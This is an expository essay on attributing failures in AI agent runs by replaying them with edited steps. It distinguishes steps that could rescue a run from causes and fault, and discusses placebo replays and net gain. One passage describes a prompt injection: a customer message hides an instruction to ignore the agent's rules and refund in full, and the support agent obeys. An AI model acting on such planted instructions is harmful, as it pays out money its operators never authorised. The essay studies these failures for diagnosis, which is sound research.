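# Does being fixable at a step make that step the cause of a failure?

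## Three questions about a failed run

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools, such as a database search or a payment function, and using each result to choose its next action. Several agents can share a task, each with its own role, and message one another. One complete execution of an agent or team on a task is a *run*, and each action or message in it is a *step*. The surrounding software records the run as an ordered list of steps, which papers also call a trajectory or a trace. These lists can be long. The 62 failed runs in the benchmark from *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) averaged 66 steps. In these runs, agents did simulated back-office work for an online shop (looking up orders, reading policies, issuing refunds, writing to customers).

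Each step works on what the earlier ones left behind. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, describe a run as alternating states and actions. One agent acts at a time, and its action and the current state set the probabilities for the next state. The state includes whatever a later step might depend on, such as the conversation so far, files and database records. So a mistake at step 5 changes the material for step 40, and the agent at step 40 can do its job properly on bad material. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of multi-agent systems, observe that errors often do not show when they enter a run, but spread and build up through later exchanges before surfacing as a failure.

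Somebody has to define failure. Canale and Soulis use a checker, a program that compares the shop's final records with those a correct run would leave: refunds to the cent, cancelled orders, stock movements and required emails. The checker gives a single yes or no for the whole run and doesn't identify a step where it went wrong. One of their runs took 44 steps and failed on one count, a missing or incomplete email to the customer. Without a checker, there may be no verdict. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) contrasts agents with traditional programs, which throw an exception where they break; an agent can fail silently and carry on to a wrong or unsafe output.

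Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that reading a transcript, the obvious way to find the step that mattered, cannot separate what caused a failure from what merely occurred alongside it. The same objection applies when a language model does the reading. They point to MAST, a taxonomy of how agent teams fail, whose makers also found verification failures frequently in successful runs. Finding one in the transcript of a failed run is therefore weak evidence that it caused the failure.

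*Replay* replaces the reading with an experiment. The software restores a run to its state before some step and executes it again from there, so the earlier steps stay the same and the later ones are generated anew. It can keep the original step or substitute an *edit*, which is a replacement for the step's content. If the run succeeds with the edit, the edit has rescued it, at least on that occasion. A step that has at least one such edit is a *fixable step*.

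A state is hard to restore exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp list three things to get right: the environment (files, records), the state of the running process, and the history that the agent sees. They tested 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools fail at random, using a fixed script in place of a language model. Saved copies with identical fingerprints still behaved differently from the live run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The copies lacked the current position in the stream of random numbers. Once that was saved too, the copies matched the live run in all 24 states. None of the differences changed the final grade in this test, and nobody has measured whether they would with a real model acting. Canale and Soulis avoid the problem by using an environment without randomness. They re-execute every recorded action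 and continue only if every observation matches the original byte for byte.

### A wrong refund

Runs of 66 steps are too long to reason about by hand, so here is a made-up run with four steps, each taken by a different AI agent. A shop owes a customer €40. The first agent, the proposer, writes a refund order for €400. Two approvers, who both have the purchase record, then check the order separately, and each wrongly approves it. Under the shop's rules, one approval is enough to release the money. After both approvers have decided, the sender, whose only job is to pay the amount on the approved order, pays the customer €400. The sender has no access to the purchase record and no instruction to check amounts. A run fails if the wrong amount leaves the shop's account, so this one fails.

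A *structural causal model* is a compact way to write such a case down. It has variables, one for each thing that could have gone differently, and for each variable an equation that gives its value from the variables it depends on. Here every variable is 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- A = 1: the proposer writes the wrong sum.
- B = 1 and C = 1: the first and the second approver approve the order.
- D = B or C: the sender pays the sum on the order if at least one approver approved it.
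- Failure = A and D, which comes to A and (B or C).

To keep things simple, these approvers would approve either sum, and every agent does the same thing each time it faces the same situation.

An *intervention* sets one variable by hand. Cross out its equation, write in a value, leave all the other equations alone and work out what follows. This differs from learning the value. In a real shop, news that an approver had refused an order would be a reason to suspect the amount. Setting B to 0 by hand is no such evidence, because the equation that might have tied the refusal to the amount has gone. An edit is the practical counterpart of an intervention, and replay does the working out. For the refund, one edit at a time gives this:

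| Edit | What follows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | The sender pays €400 | Failure |
| A: the proposer writes €40 | Both approvers approve and the sender pays €40 | Success |
| B: the first approver refuses | The second approval still releases €400 | Failure |
| C: the second approver refuses | The first approval still releases €400 | Failure |
| D: the sender pays €40 | The customer gets the right sum | Success |

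Editing either A or D rescues the run, but editing only B or only C does not. Yet three agents made mistakes, and the sender was not one of them.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) models real agent runs in the same way, with the language model replacing the equation for each action. Because the language model's actions are partly random, an intervention gives a spread of outcomes, whereas the refund model gives just one. Shah's software can sample the action again, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, change the history at that point, or switch to another model from there on.

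Whoever builds a model chooses its variables, and an analysis of the model can find causes only among them. *CausalLoss-Fin* (2026) reports a test on simulated financial agents, with faults planted in both the infrastructure and the agents' decisions. A baseline with variables only for the agents' steps attributed every infrastructure failure to an agent. It attributed $114,383.40 of losses to decisions, and repairing those decisions recovered none of the money. The refund model likewise has no variable for the rule that one approval is enough, so no analysis of it can show that the rule is at fault.

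### Rescue, cause and fault

A failed run raises three questions: which steps could have been edited to rescue it, what caused the failure, and who was at fault. Much of the work on agents uses one test for all three. *CausalFlow* (2026), which describes a method for finding and repairing failed steps, treats a step as responsible if replacing it and working through the consequences changes the outcome. Zhang and colleagues start from actions already judged to be mistakes, look for one whose correction turns failure into success, and call the agent that took it the "failure-responsible agent". Both use "responsible" without separating the three questions.

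Replay is well suited to the question about rescue, which can be answered by trying an edit and looking at the outcome. Often more than one edit works. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. One can make it read the policy at step 5 or correct the amount at step 40, and their benchmark gives credit for either. They state that an effective intervention need not be where the failure began. In the recorded 44-step run with the faulty email, nine of the 13 language models that diagnosed it proposed a new email at step 43, and the run then succeeded in at least four of five replays. Two others had the agent look up a particular order at step 34, and the run succeeded in three of five.

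Asking what caused a failure means asking about the run that actually happened. In Shah's example, a support agent receives a customer message with a hidden instruction to ignore its rules and refund in full. The agent finds the order, decides to pay, calls the refund tool and then sends the customer a polite note. Shah calls it a category error to blame the step that issued the refund, since that step only carried out a decision made one step earlier. Blocking the payment would still have kept the money in the account, so a step can be a good place to stop a failure even if it explains the failure poorly.

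*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a rule for attributing a failure to one step when more than one repair looks capable of saving the run. The rule favours the step that introduced the error over those that only execute it, pass it on or expose it. For the refund, this would favour the proposer over the sender, which seems right. But the paper justifies the rule by principles about where responsibility lies, so it uses a view about fault to choose between the repairs. The rule also doesn't cover the case of two approvers where repairing either one alone fails to save the run. Qi and colleagues note that most existing methods assume one cause and one effect. Philosophers and computer scientists have built theories of causation around cases that break that assumption.

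A step is at fault if it departed from what it should have done, given its task and what it had been told. Replaying the run cannot establish what the step should have done. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a planner that selects an obsolete software interface, a coding agent that implements the plan faithfully, and a verifier that reports the breakage. The planner seems to be at fault, provided it could have known about the current interface. If the index it consulted served outdated documentation, the fault may lie further back. In Jarmak's view, the verifier is not responsible just because it could have caught the problem earlier; it must also have had a duty to check. A record of the run can support such a judgment only if it includes what each step received and was supposed to do.

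People also disagree about what a step should have done. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts who marked the failure-inducing steps in 289 runs differed in up to about 60% of cases. In one illustration, an analyst expects the team to search the web first, while another finds it acceptable to start by writing code, so they fault different steps. More replays would not resolve their disagreement, because they agree on what happened.

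Fault and causation can each occur without the other. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), a proposed audit system for teams of AI agents and robots, separates them using the elements of negligence law: duty, breach, causation and harm. It can report that an agent breached a duty but that the breach changed nothing. It also flags agents that only relayed what others had sent them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes harm that emerges from many individually reasonable actions, none of them decisive. Such harm has causes, but there may have been no wrongdoing by any agent.

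### Who wants which answer

An engineer with a broken system mostly wants it working again quickly and with little effort, so knowing what change would rescue the run may be enough. *CausalLoss-Fin* reports that finding a smallest sufficient repair took 2.3 replays per episode and recovered all of the recoverable loss, while dividing the whole loss among all the messages took 280.1. By this reasoning, an engineer could add an amount check to the sender in the refund team and stop there, even though the sender had made no mistake.

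People who train models have to be more careful. *Repairs for Whom?* (2026) describes a training method for software agents, Counterfactual Rollout Replay, that copies the environment, substitutes one action and lets the same model continue. Comparing the outcomes shows which action would have turned out better. If applied uncritically to the refund, the method would reward a sender for overriding approved orders based on information it never had. It would not correct the approvers, because changing either verdict alone would not change the outcome. A trainer presumably wants approvers that check amounts and a sender that follows the order. To train for that, the trainer has to determine fault, using the rescue results as evidence at most.

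Accident investigators look further back than either. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), the main goal of analysing incidents is to prevent future ones, partly by improving how organisations work. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) therefore traces an incident through the agent's own errors of understanding or decision to the context it worked in and the way its developers built it. If an agent leaks private data after reading a malicious web page, the account should include both the poor filtering of inputs and the agent's access to that page, since different people can fix each. This approach is modelled on aviation. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out to insurers that aviation investigators almost always study the maintenance schedules, training and communication behind a technical failure. For the refund, an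 investigator would ask why two separate checks missed the same error and who decided that one approval was enough.

Du and Chen name four parties with an interest in a failure once somebody has to pay for it: an operator choosing repairs, an insurer estimating the damage, a regulator who wants an explanation, and the vendor of the suspected part. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds that finding which agent caused an outcome is separate from finding who authorised that agent to act. In the refund team, the sender acted on an approved order, so an inquiry into who authorised the payment leads back to the two approvals, even though editing either one alone would not change the outcome.

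## What it means for a step to be fixable

The best-known version of the test comes from Zhang, Yin and colleagues, who in 2025 built Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents. They write Z(τ) = 1 if a run τ failed and Z(τ) = 0 if it succeeded. Now take what agent i did at step t, put a correct action in its place, and let the later steps follow from there. Call the resulting run τ′. An indicator records whether the correction made the difference:

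- Δ(i, t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0
- Δ(i, t) = 0 otherwise

Several steps of one run can have Δ = 1. Zhang, Yin and colleagues call only the earliest one the *decisive error*.

*Abduct, Act, Predict* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the 184 runs in Who&When. In 126 of them, an algorithm had assembled the team of agents to suit a particular question. The other 58 are by Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents for browsing the web and handling files, and some of these have as many as 130 steps. Human experts read the logs and marked the decisive errors. They could not apply the definition exactly because, as *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out, an annotator can neither obtain an ideal replacement action nor regenerate the run from the corrected step. The experts had to imagine both, so their labels are informed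 guesses at the value of Δ.

*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adopts the definition and automates the search. It defines the decisive error as the earliest action whose correction is sufficient for success, where an oracle supplies a perfect correction. In practice, a language model, DeepSeek-R1, stands in for the oracle. It sees the whole run, any error messages and the correct solution to the task. Starting at the first step, the model proposes one small correction, under instructions not to give away the full solution, and the software reruns the rest of the task. If the run still fails, the model moves on to the next step. The search stops at the first success, and the step corrected in that run is labeled the decisive error.

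This is much closer to the definition than reading a log, but the label still depends on the model that proposes the corrections. If its one proposal at step 3 fails, the search goes on to step 4, even if a better edit at step 3 would have worked. The search also stops at the first success, so it doesn't record how many later steps were fixable too. Unlike Who&When's annotators, who were looking for mistakes, the model in *AgenTracer* corrects each step in turn without any check that the original action was a mistake.

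Zhang, Wang and colleagues produced more labels by taking successful runs, corrupting a randomly chosen step in each and rerunning the rest. If the run then failed, they defined the corrupted step as the decisive error. Restoring the original action is a known fix for that step, but an earlier step may also have been fixable. Suppose someone corrupts a correct refund run so that the sender pays €400 on an order for €40. The proposer, which acted earlier, might have prevented the error by spelling out the amount in words. *Who&When Pro* (2026), a successor to the first benchmark, has 12,326 failures made by injecting an error after an exact replay of the successful steps before it. The exact replay addresses a concern, relayed by Pakhomov and Nijkamp, that regenerating the whole run may also change the steps before the injected error.

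### One working edit is enough

*CausalFlow* gives every step a number, the Causal Responsibility Score. A language model proposes K replacements for the step, and for each one the method determines whether the run would then succeed. With a bracket that equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false, the score is

CRS(step) = max over k = 1, …, K of [the run succeeds with edit k]

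A step's score is the maximum of its edits' scores, each of which is 0 or 1, so a step scores 1 if any of its edits works. The software stops trying edits after the first success. In the main experiments, K was 3.

The score tests whether some edit to the step rescues the run. One successful edit is enough to prove this, unless it succeeded by luck. A score of 1 is therefore much better evidence that such an edit exists than a score of 0 is that none does, since a fourth attempt might have worked after three failed. The score also doesn't measure how specific the edit has to be, so a step that almost any sensible replacement would fix scores the same as a step that needs one exact sentence.

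Whether a step is fixable depends on which edits are allowed. If any text is allowed, an edit could insert the right answer into an early message, with an instruction for the other agents to use it. That would rescue nearly any run, so nearly every step would be fixable. *CausalFlow* guards against this by preferring small edits. Among the edits that work, it selects the one that keeps the most tokens (the word fragments that language models process) in their original positions. But even a small edit can supply the whole answer. If the right answer is €40, for example, changing €400 to €40 does so by removing one character.

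In *CausalFlow*, the model that proposes edits also sees the right answer, with an instruction to treat it as reference only. When the experimenters withheld the answer, the share of successful proposals fell from 62.6% to 41.4% on difficult web questions, though with only 21 runs, and from 64.7% to 58.7% on medical browsing tasks. It barely changed for arithmetic and rose by six points for programming. *CausalFlow* attributes this pattern to the lack of a strict checker for web tasks. Some edits may also have given the agent facts it could not have known at that point, in which case those steps were fixable only with hindsight.

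Overall, *CausalFlow* reports repairs for 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%:

| Benchmark | Task | Failed runs | Repaired | Basis for calling it a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School arithmetic | 330 | 173 | A model's prediction |
| MBPP | Short Python programs | 488 | 201 | Tests on the executed program |
| SealQA Hard | Difficult web questions | 146 | 32 | A model's prediction or grading |
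| MedBrowseComp | Medical browsing | 335 | 149 | A model's prediction or grading |

Only the 201 programming repairs were clearly tested by execution, and even there the reported 523 passes and 488 failures add up to more than the stated 947 problems. For the arithmetic problems, *CausalFlow* describes predicted outcomes in the main text but deterministic execution in an appendix. A manual check of 30 repairs from each of the two web benchmarks was fairly reassuring, with 20 of 22 and 25 of 29 correct after unclear cases were excluded. Still, for well over half of the 555 repairs, the evidence that the step was fixable seems to be a model's prediction of what would have happened.

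*CausalFlow* also reports a "precision" for the score, ranging from 0.68 on SealQA Hard to 0.84 on MBPP. Because the true causes in these runs are unknown, as the paper acknowledges, it counts a step as correct if at least one proposed edit flips the outcome, rather than comparing the step with the true cause. A step scores 1 under the same condition, so the formula, taken literally, can only give a precision of 1. The lower figures presumably come from a second round of edits or checks. If so, they measure how often a rescue worked again, which is useful to know but could not show that a step caused the failure.

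*CausalFlow* reports that in most repaired runs only one or two steps score 1, and concludes that many failures are local. Another of its ablations is hard to reconcile with this conclusion. With five proposals per step, 615 of 825 steps in 100 arithmetic runs had at least two edits that worked, or about six such steps per run. If a model predicted those outcomes, it may have overestimated how often edits worked. Even so, the figure suggests that fixable steps can be very common, and that finding one does little to narrow down what went wrong. A failed run can also be repaired without identifying a fixable step. Self-Refine, an older method in which a model criticises and rewrites its whole answer, repaired 384 of 478 failures on the programming benchmark, about twice *CausalFlow*'s rate. *CausalFlow*'s main advantage there is that its edits were smaller.

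### Choosing among fixable steps

In the refund run, A (the proposer's order) and D (the sender's payment) are both fixable steps, and the replays don't rank one above the other. *AgenTracer*'s search would try A first, succeed and stop. *CausalFlow* would give both steps a score of 1 if one of the three proposals corrects the amount and a closing message follows the payment, since it doesn't score a run's last step. Under Who&When's definition, A is the decisive error because it comes before D and because the sender made no mistake.

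The earliest-step rule is not a causal principle, although it resembles one because causes come before effects. Suppose the wrong order in the example comes from outside the team, the shop requires both approvals instead of one, and both approvers wrongly approve. Either refusal would keep the money in the account, so both approvals are fixable steps, and the rule labels the first one as the decisive error. If the two checks were swapped, the label would move to the other approver, even though both approvers would have done the same things and the same €400 would have left the account for the same reasons.

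*ReCast* (2026) also uses the earliest step as its target. It explicitly defines the root cause as "unique by definition", and the label does not imply that the other steps are free of error. The root cause is unique because any non-empty set of step numbers has a smallest member. Taking the minimum gives a benchmark the one answer per run that it needs to score predictions.

There is also a practical reason to prefer the earliest step. Zhang, Wang and colleagues give the example of a team that had to find the region with the highest sales of infant formula in the first quarter of 2024. One model attributed the failure to a code error at step 6, but the first error was at step 2, where the web-browsing agent fetched a file with the wrong date. This only became apparent at step 11. A fix at step 2 keeps the bad file from reaching any later agent.

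Shah chooses the *latest* step instead. His basic method has the same model decide again at a given step many times, rather than substituting a better action, and counts how often the run still fails. Deciding again at an early step also means deciding again at every later one, so an early step that hardly matters can appear to have an effect only because a later, important step was resampled too. Shah therefore takes the last step whose measured effect is still clearly different from zero and calls it the point of commitment. After it, deciding again no longer prevents the failure. The refund agents are deterministic, so resampling them would change nothing. But the same idea can be applied to edits by choosing the last step where an edit still prevents the failure. That step is the sender's, whereas the earliest rule picks the proposer from the same replay results.

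Other selection rules are looser. In *DeFA* (2026), a language model judges which errors could have been corrected to save the run and, if several qualify, compares how directly each explains the failure. In one illustration, an agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, another agent uses it to compare two rankings at step 16, and step 19 gives the resulting count. *DeFA* selects step 16. Canale and Soulis credit any intervention that works, so they don't need to choose between steps.

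None of this helps if no single edit works. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, extend the definition to such runs by choosing the step whose correction reduces the failure most. That requires a graded measure of failure. If the outcome is only pass or fail and no single correction changes a fail to a pass, every reduction is zero and the rule gives no way to choose between steps. Yeh and colleagues drop the requirement of a single fix. They say a step contributes to a failure if it was erroneous given what came before, nobody corrected the error later, and it "contributes to the failure". In the original refund, this definition would exclude the sender, include the proposer and probably include both approvers. But it doesn't explain "contributes", so it doesn't settle whether the first approval contributed when the second would have released the money anyway. Replaying the run with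 one edit at a time will not settle that either.

### From fixable to guilty

Despite these gaps, the test has several strengths, above all that researchers can carry it out. Someone who doubts the result can restore the run, make the same edit and see whether the outcome changes. Few researchers have run the test. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language-model coders review 41 papers on agent failure. One coder counted 22 papers that change the history or state in the middle of a run, and the other counted 13. The first found only one paper that restores a working intermediate state and continues with the same agent, and the second found three. Some papers define the decisive step as one where a correction would flip the outcome, but then have a model estimate from the log whether it would.

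Methods that pick out a step by reading the log have done poorly on Who&When. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) compared GPT-4o with a simple formula that adds up signs of trouble in the text, such as error messages, repetition and drift from the task, and picks the step with the highest total. Each found the labelled step in 17.2% of the 58 hand-built runs. Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model, found it 19.0% of the time in tests by Zhang, Wang and colleagues. Accuracy is lower on long logs. Wang and colleagues cite an average of around 15% for logs of ten steps and almost zero for logs of nearly a hundred.

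Even imagining the test seems to help. Weng and colleagues had a model guess the hidden reason for an action, define a minimal correction, and then simulate the next three to five turns. Accuracy rose from 12.1% to 29.3% on the hand-built runs and from 16.7% to 47.5% on the rest. All these scores measure agreement with people who had read the logs, and In and colleagues argue that the low scores are largely due to requiring a single right step per run. Actually making the edit and rerunning avoids that dispute, because the run succeeds or fails regardless of the labels.

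A successful replay also gives the engineer a replacement step that has worked at least once, which a diagnosis usually doesn't. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a small model on labels from their replays and injected errors, then gave its diagnoses to existing agent systems before those systems tried again. Performance improved by 4.8% to 14.2%. Yeh and colleagues object that replay requires extra computation and an environment that can be re-simulated at every step, which most settings don't offer. That seems a fair objection to relying on replay everywhere, but not to the evidence replay gives where it is possible.

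The trouble starts when a successful edit has to carry more than this. *AgenTracer*, for instance, goes straight from a flipped outcome to a root cause and a responsible agent. Spelled out, the reasoning from a fixable step to a guilty one needs three premises:

1. If an edit to a step flips the outcome, the outcome depended on that step.
2. What an outcome depends on is its cause.
3. The cause is where the fault lies.

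The first premise is weak when chance affects the outcome. An agent that fails a task may complete it on a second try with the original step unchanged, so a success after an edit may not be due to the edit.

The second premise holds in many ordinary cases, and it seems right for the proposer's €400. But the phrase "its cause" implies a single cause, and an outcome usually depends on many things. People also tend to reverse the premise and assume that something cannot have caused an outcome that does not depend on it. In the original refund, the failure does not depend on either approval alone, but it would be odd to conclude that the approvals had nothing to do with the money leaving.

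The third premise is false for the sender, because the sender did what it should have done. Who&When avoids this problem by considering only mistakes as candidates. A flipped outcome can then show which mistakes mattered to the result, but the annotators decided which steps were mistakes.

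## Whether the edit or a second try rescued the run

Replaying a run after editing one step also regenerates everything after that step. The agent writes new messages, makes new tool calls and may get different results, so the run can succeed even if the edit did nothing useful. Language models generate text partly at random, and a setting called the temperature controls how much. A temperature of 0 should in principle remove the randomness, but Shah notes that hosted models still vary at 0 because rounding errors in their arithmetic depend on how many requests the server processes together.

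Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, measured how unstable outcomes are. They gave 200 web tasks to three systems for running teams of agents, all at temperature 0, and collected 536 failed runs. They also reran 54 successful runs three times each with nothing changed. Of these 162 reruns, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 original runs had at least one failed rerun.

If successes turn into failures this easily, some failures will turn into successes without help. Up to three fresh starts without guidance rescued 6.9% of the 536 failures. The rate is low because the tasks are hard. Luan and colleagues also gave the agents feedback before each fresh start. The rate was 4.3% when the agents reflected on their own failed answer and 3.7% when they received comments from a separate critic. Someone who had tested only the critic would have counted 20 rescues and probably credited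 the criticism, although the agents did better with no feedback.

In one of these cases the agents had to find how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023. The web pages they extracted didn't contain the weather records, so the run failed. On a fresh start the agents still didn't have the records. They admitted relying on general historical patterns and answered 30%, which the checker accepted.

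A fresh start also reruns the early steps, which may change. SymTrace, Luan and colleagues' software, instead feeds the agents their recorded results up to a chosen point and lets them act live from there. A language model judged that, with no edit, the same failure recurred in 80.8% of these replays and 68.0% of fresh starts. Most replays kept only two or three recorded events. Where they kept nine or more, the gap between the two methods grew to about 26 percentage points. Keeping the early steps fixed therefore makes a failure more likely to recur, but in roughly a fifth of the replays it still didn't. Some of the variation came from outside the agents. In one case, Wikipedia's server answered a request in the original run but refused it in the replay.

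### Giving the original step a second try

The remedy is to replay the original step as well. The software restores the run to the state before the step, puts the original content back and lets the agent carry on. This is a *placebo* replay: the agent gets the same restart and the same second try, but no correction. *Repairs for Whom?* defines the *net gain* of an edit as the difference between the two success rates:

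net gain = P(success after the edit) − P(success after the original step)

Suppose a run succeeds in 60% of replays after an edit and in 45% when the original step is kept. The edit raises the success rate by 15 points, but anyone who looked only at the edited replays might credit it with the full 60%.

A single replay is less reliable. In this example, a useless edit that leaves the success rate at 45% passes a one-replay test 45% of the time. A rule like the one in *CausalFlow*, which tries up to three edits and stops at the first success, would pass a step with three useless edits 83% of the time if it replayed each edit once. *DoVer* (2025), which treats a diagnosis as a hypothesis to test by intervention, requires success in two of three replays. Under that rule, the useless edit would still pass 43% of the time, and the useful one only 65%. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting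 the difference between success rates of 60% and 45% at the usual 5% significance level, one needs about 170 replays with the edit and 170 without it.

*Repairs for Whom?* tried acceptance rules of this sort on failed runs in two simulated environments. The rules accepted an edit after one success, after two successes in three tries, or at the earliest step where any edit succeeded. The edits they chose fell 23 to 58 points of success probability short of edits chosen by measured net gain. This is partly because the rules don't rank the edits they accept, so they treat a slightly helpful edit the same as a very helpful one.

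When chance is involved, it seems best to call a step fixable only if at least one edit to it has a positive net gain. This is a claim about chances, so it leaves open whether the edit would have saved the particular run that failed. Imagine 100 possible futures from the restored state, each with its random outcomes fixed in advance. The original step succeeds in 45 of them and the edit in 60. If the edit also succeeds in all of those 45, it saves only 15 of the 55 futures that would have failed. But it might save all 55 and cause failure in 40 of the others, and the two success rates would be the same. So the chance that the edit would have saved the recorded run is between 27% and 100%, and more replays of this kind won't narrow that range.

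To narrow down whether the edit or the second try rescued the run, one would have to replay the run with the edit and the same random numbers as the original. Shah mentions this method but leaves it for later work, since it is hard to do once the two versions of the agent are reading different text.

*MASIF* (Huang, Narechania and Sinha, 2026) compared edits with placebos in seven settings, with 50 failed runs in each. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, marked local errors in the runs and wrote a correction for each. The study then replayed the runs from each error, both with the error left in and with the correction. The table gives the share of failures rescued.

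| Agent team | Tasks | Error left in | Error corrected | Net gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Exam questions (MMLU) | 1.0% | 47.2% | +46.2 (33.0 to 60.0) |
| MathChat | Exam questions (MMLU) | 1.0% | 42.0% | +41.0 (28.6 to 53.8) |
| ChatDev | Exam questions (MMLU) | 8.0% | 35.8% | +27.8 (15.8 to 39.9) |
| MathChat | Olympiad problems | 28.0% | 51.0% | +23.0 (7.9 to 38.4) |
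| MathChat | School arithmetic (GSMPlus) | 42.1% | 49.4% | +7.3 (−3.0 to 17.7) |
| Magentic-One | General assistance (GAIA) | 2.7% | 7.6% | +4.9 (−2.9 to 12.8) |
| MrlX | Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 9.5% | 5.8% | −3.7 (−11.0 to 2.5) |

The placebo shows that the two highest success rates after correction, 51.0% and 49.4%, are not equally good evidence. On school arithmetic, MathChat's agents rescued 42.1% of their failures in the placebo condition, with the error still in place, and correcting it added nothing that Huang and colleagues could distinguish from chance. The same agents' placebo rate on exam questions was 1.0%, so a placebo rate measured on one kind of task is no guide to the rate on another.

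The first four rows are good evidence that the corrections had an effect. They also fit a little awkwardly with Huang and colleagues' description of these errors as local mistakes that don't individually determine the outcome. If correcting one such mistake rescues nearly half of the failed runs, many of these mistakes were fixable steps. Alternatively, the corrections may have done more than repair a local mistake. On a multiple-choice exam question, a correction from a strong model may come close to supplying the answer. A placebo removes the luck of a second try from the score, but not any help contained in the edit.

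Other studies have used partial controls. Luan and colleagues had software watch for symptoms of trouble, such as repeated actions, and replay the run from the suspicious step with an instruction matched to the symptom. This rescued 20.1% of the 536 failures in a single try. Intervening at a random step without that evidence rescued 3.7%, and at the last step 1.3%. Second tries alone can't explain a gap that large. But Luan and colleagues didn't separate the benefit of choosing a better step from that of giving a better instruction.

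A control is more necessary when a flip decides the diagnosis. *REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an error step, patches it and replays the run. If the outcome flips, it uses the flip as evidence to refine the diagnosis. It reports better localisation than other methods using the same model on all four of its benchmarks. But if the wrong step were patched and the outcome flipped by chance, the flip would count as evidence for that step. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, *REFLECT* includes placebo and wrong-step controls, but runs them at temperature 0.2 and the patched replays at 0. Any difference between them could then be partly due to temperature.

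### Failures that survive a second try

Canale and Soulis's benchmark score controls for the effect of a second try. For each diagnosis, they replay the proposed edit five times and the agent's original action five times at the same step. The score, which they call causal repair, is the difference between the two sets of results. The edit must be a single tool call. The software discards explanatory text and shortens other text, so the diagnosing model can't pass the agent a set of instructions.

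They also selected for failures that a second try would seldom fix. An agent had to fail a task in at least two of three attempts, including the original. They then replayed its own action at the first irreversible step, such as a refund or an email, and kept the failure only if at most one of five replays succeeded. For the 62 failures they kept, these replays succeeded 3.5% of the time on average. When they replayed the original action at a random step instead, the agents succeeded 27.7% of the time. Presumably many of the random steps came before the first irreversible one, when the agent could still look up what it had missed. Because a second try can succeed much more often just a few steps earlier, the placebo has to be at the same step as the edit.

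The best of the 13 diagnosing models, Grok 4.7, had an average net gain of 51.3 points (95% interval 40 to 63), and the lowest-scoring model had 32.3. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons, so the ranking means little. The evidence that single edits often rescued these runs is much stronger, since even the weakest model's interval starts at 22 points. Five of the 62 failures were not repaired by any model. Canale and Soulis suggest that some failures combine several independent mistakes, which one action cannot fix.

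The placebo can also show that an edit does harm, where a test without one would show only that the edit didn't work. In the 44-step run with the faulty email, Gemini 3.8 Flash proposed raising a refund at step 42 from €2.66 to €12.26. All five replays with this edit failed. Three of the five placebo replays, which kept the original refund, succeeded because the agent wrote the email again and sometimes got it right. The edit's net gain was therefore −60 points.

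Canale and Soulis also forced one model, GPT-6.1 Sol, to intervene at the last step of every run, while leaving it free to choose the action. They tried this because always naming the last step does well on some benchmarks that score against labels. The model's score fell from 45.2 to 28.1 points. Yet when models chose the last step themselves, the run succeeded 90% of the time, mostly because these runs lacked only one final action and adding it was enough. A single action at the end can do much less when an agent has already paid out wrong refunds. Chance can't rescue a run at the last step either, since replaying the original final action reproduces the failure.

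All of these models had access to the whole run and to the fact that it had failed. In a second test, five models received the same runs as they unfolded and could replace one irreversible action before it happened, without information about whether the run would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol's net gain on the 62 failures was 30.6 points in this test, compared with 45.2 with hindsight. The three other models that took both tests showed no clear difference. At least one model was therefore better at finding a working edit in hindsight than at recognising when to make it during the run.

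### Restoring the wrong state

A net gain compares two sets of replays from the same restored state. If that state is wrong, the comparison may still be fair, but it describes a run that never happened. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's test with randomly failing tools shows how this error can go unnoticed. Five copies restored with the same random seed agreed with one another in every state, even where they differed from the live run, so checking them against each other would not have exposed the problem. The copies were missing their position in the random stream, and only a comparison with the live run, or with a state rebuilt by re-executing the earlier steps, revealed this.

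They hit a simpler problem in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone apps. Copying back the saved database files raised no error but had no effect, because the program was still using a version of the database held in memory. A check of the restored state's contents revealed the problem.

A hosted language model adds another obstacle. Pakhomov and Nijkamp re-sent identical requests with the same seed to one such model, and none of the four pairs of answers matched. On a server they controlled, all 34 repeated calls matched. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that exact replay may be out of reach for many commercial models. Net gain requires only that the restored run have the same chances as the original, though someone still has to check this by comparing restored runs with unedited ones. None of the replay methods Pakhomov and Nijkamp reviewed, including those of Shah, *DoVer* and *REFLECT*,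 reports the kind of measured agreement rate its claims need.

### The last chance to save a run

Shah has the same model redo a step many times to see whether the outcome was still undecided at that point. But the agent also redoes every later step, so a step that does nothing can seem to matter.

In a made-up example, an agent searches for information, writes a plan, carries it out and checks the result. The plan is wrong half the time, and the check catches and fixes a wrong plan one time in five. Nothing else affects the outcome. In the recorded run, the plan was wrong and the check missed it.

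| Step | Success if the agent redoes this step and all later ones | Success if it keeps this step and redoes the later ones | Difference |
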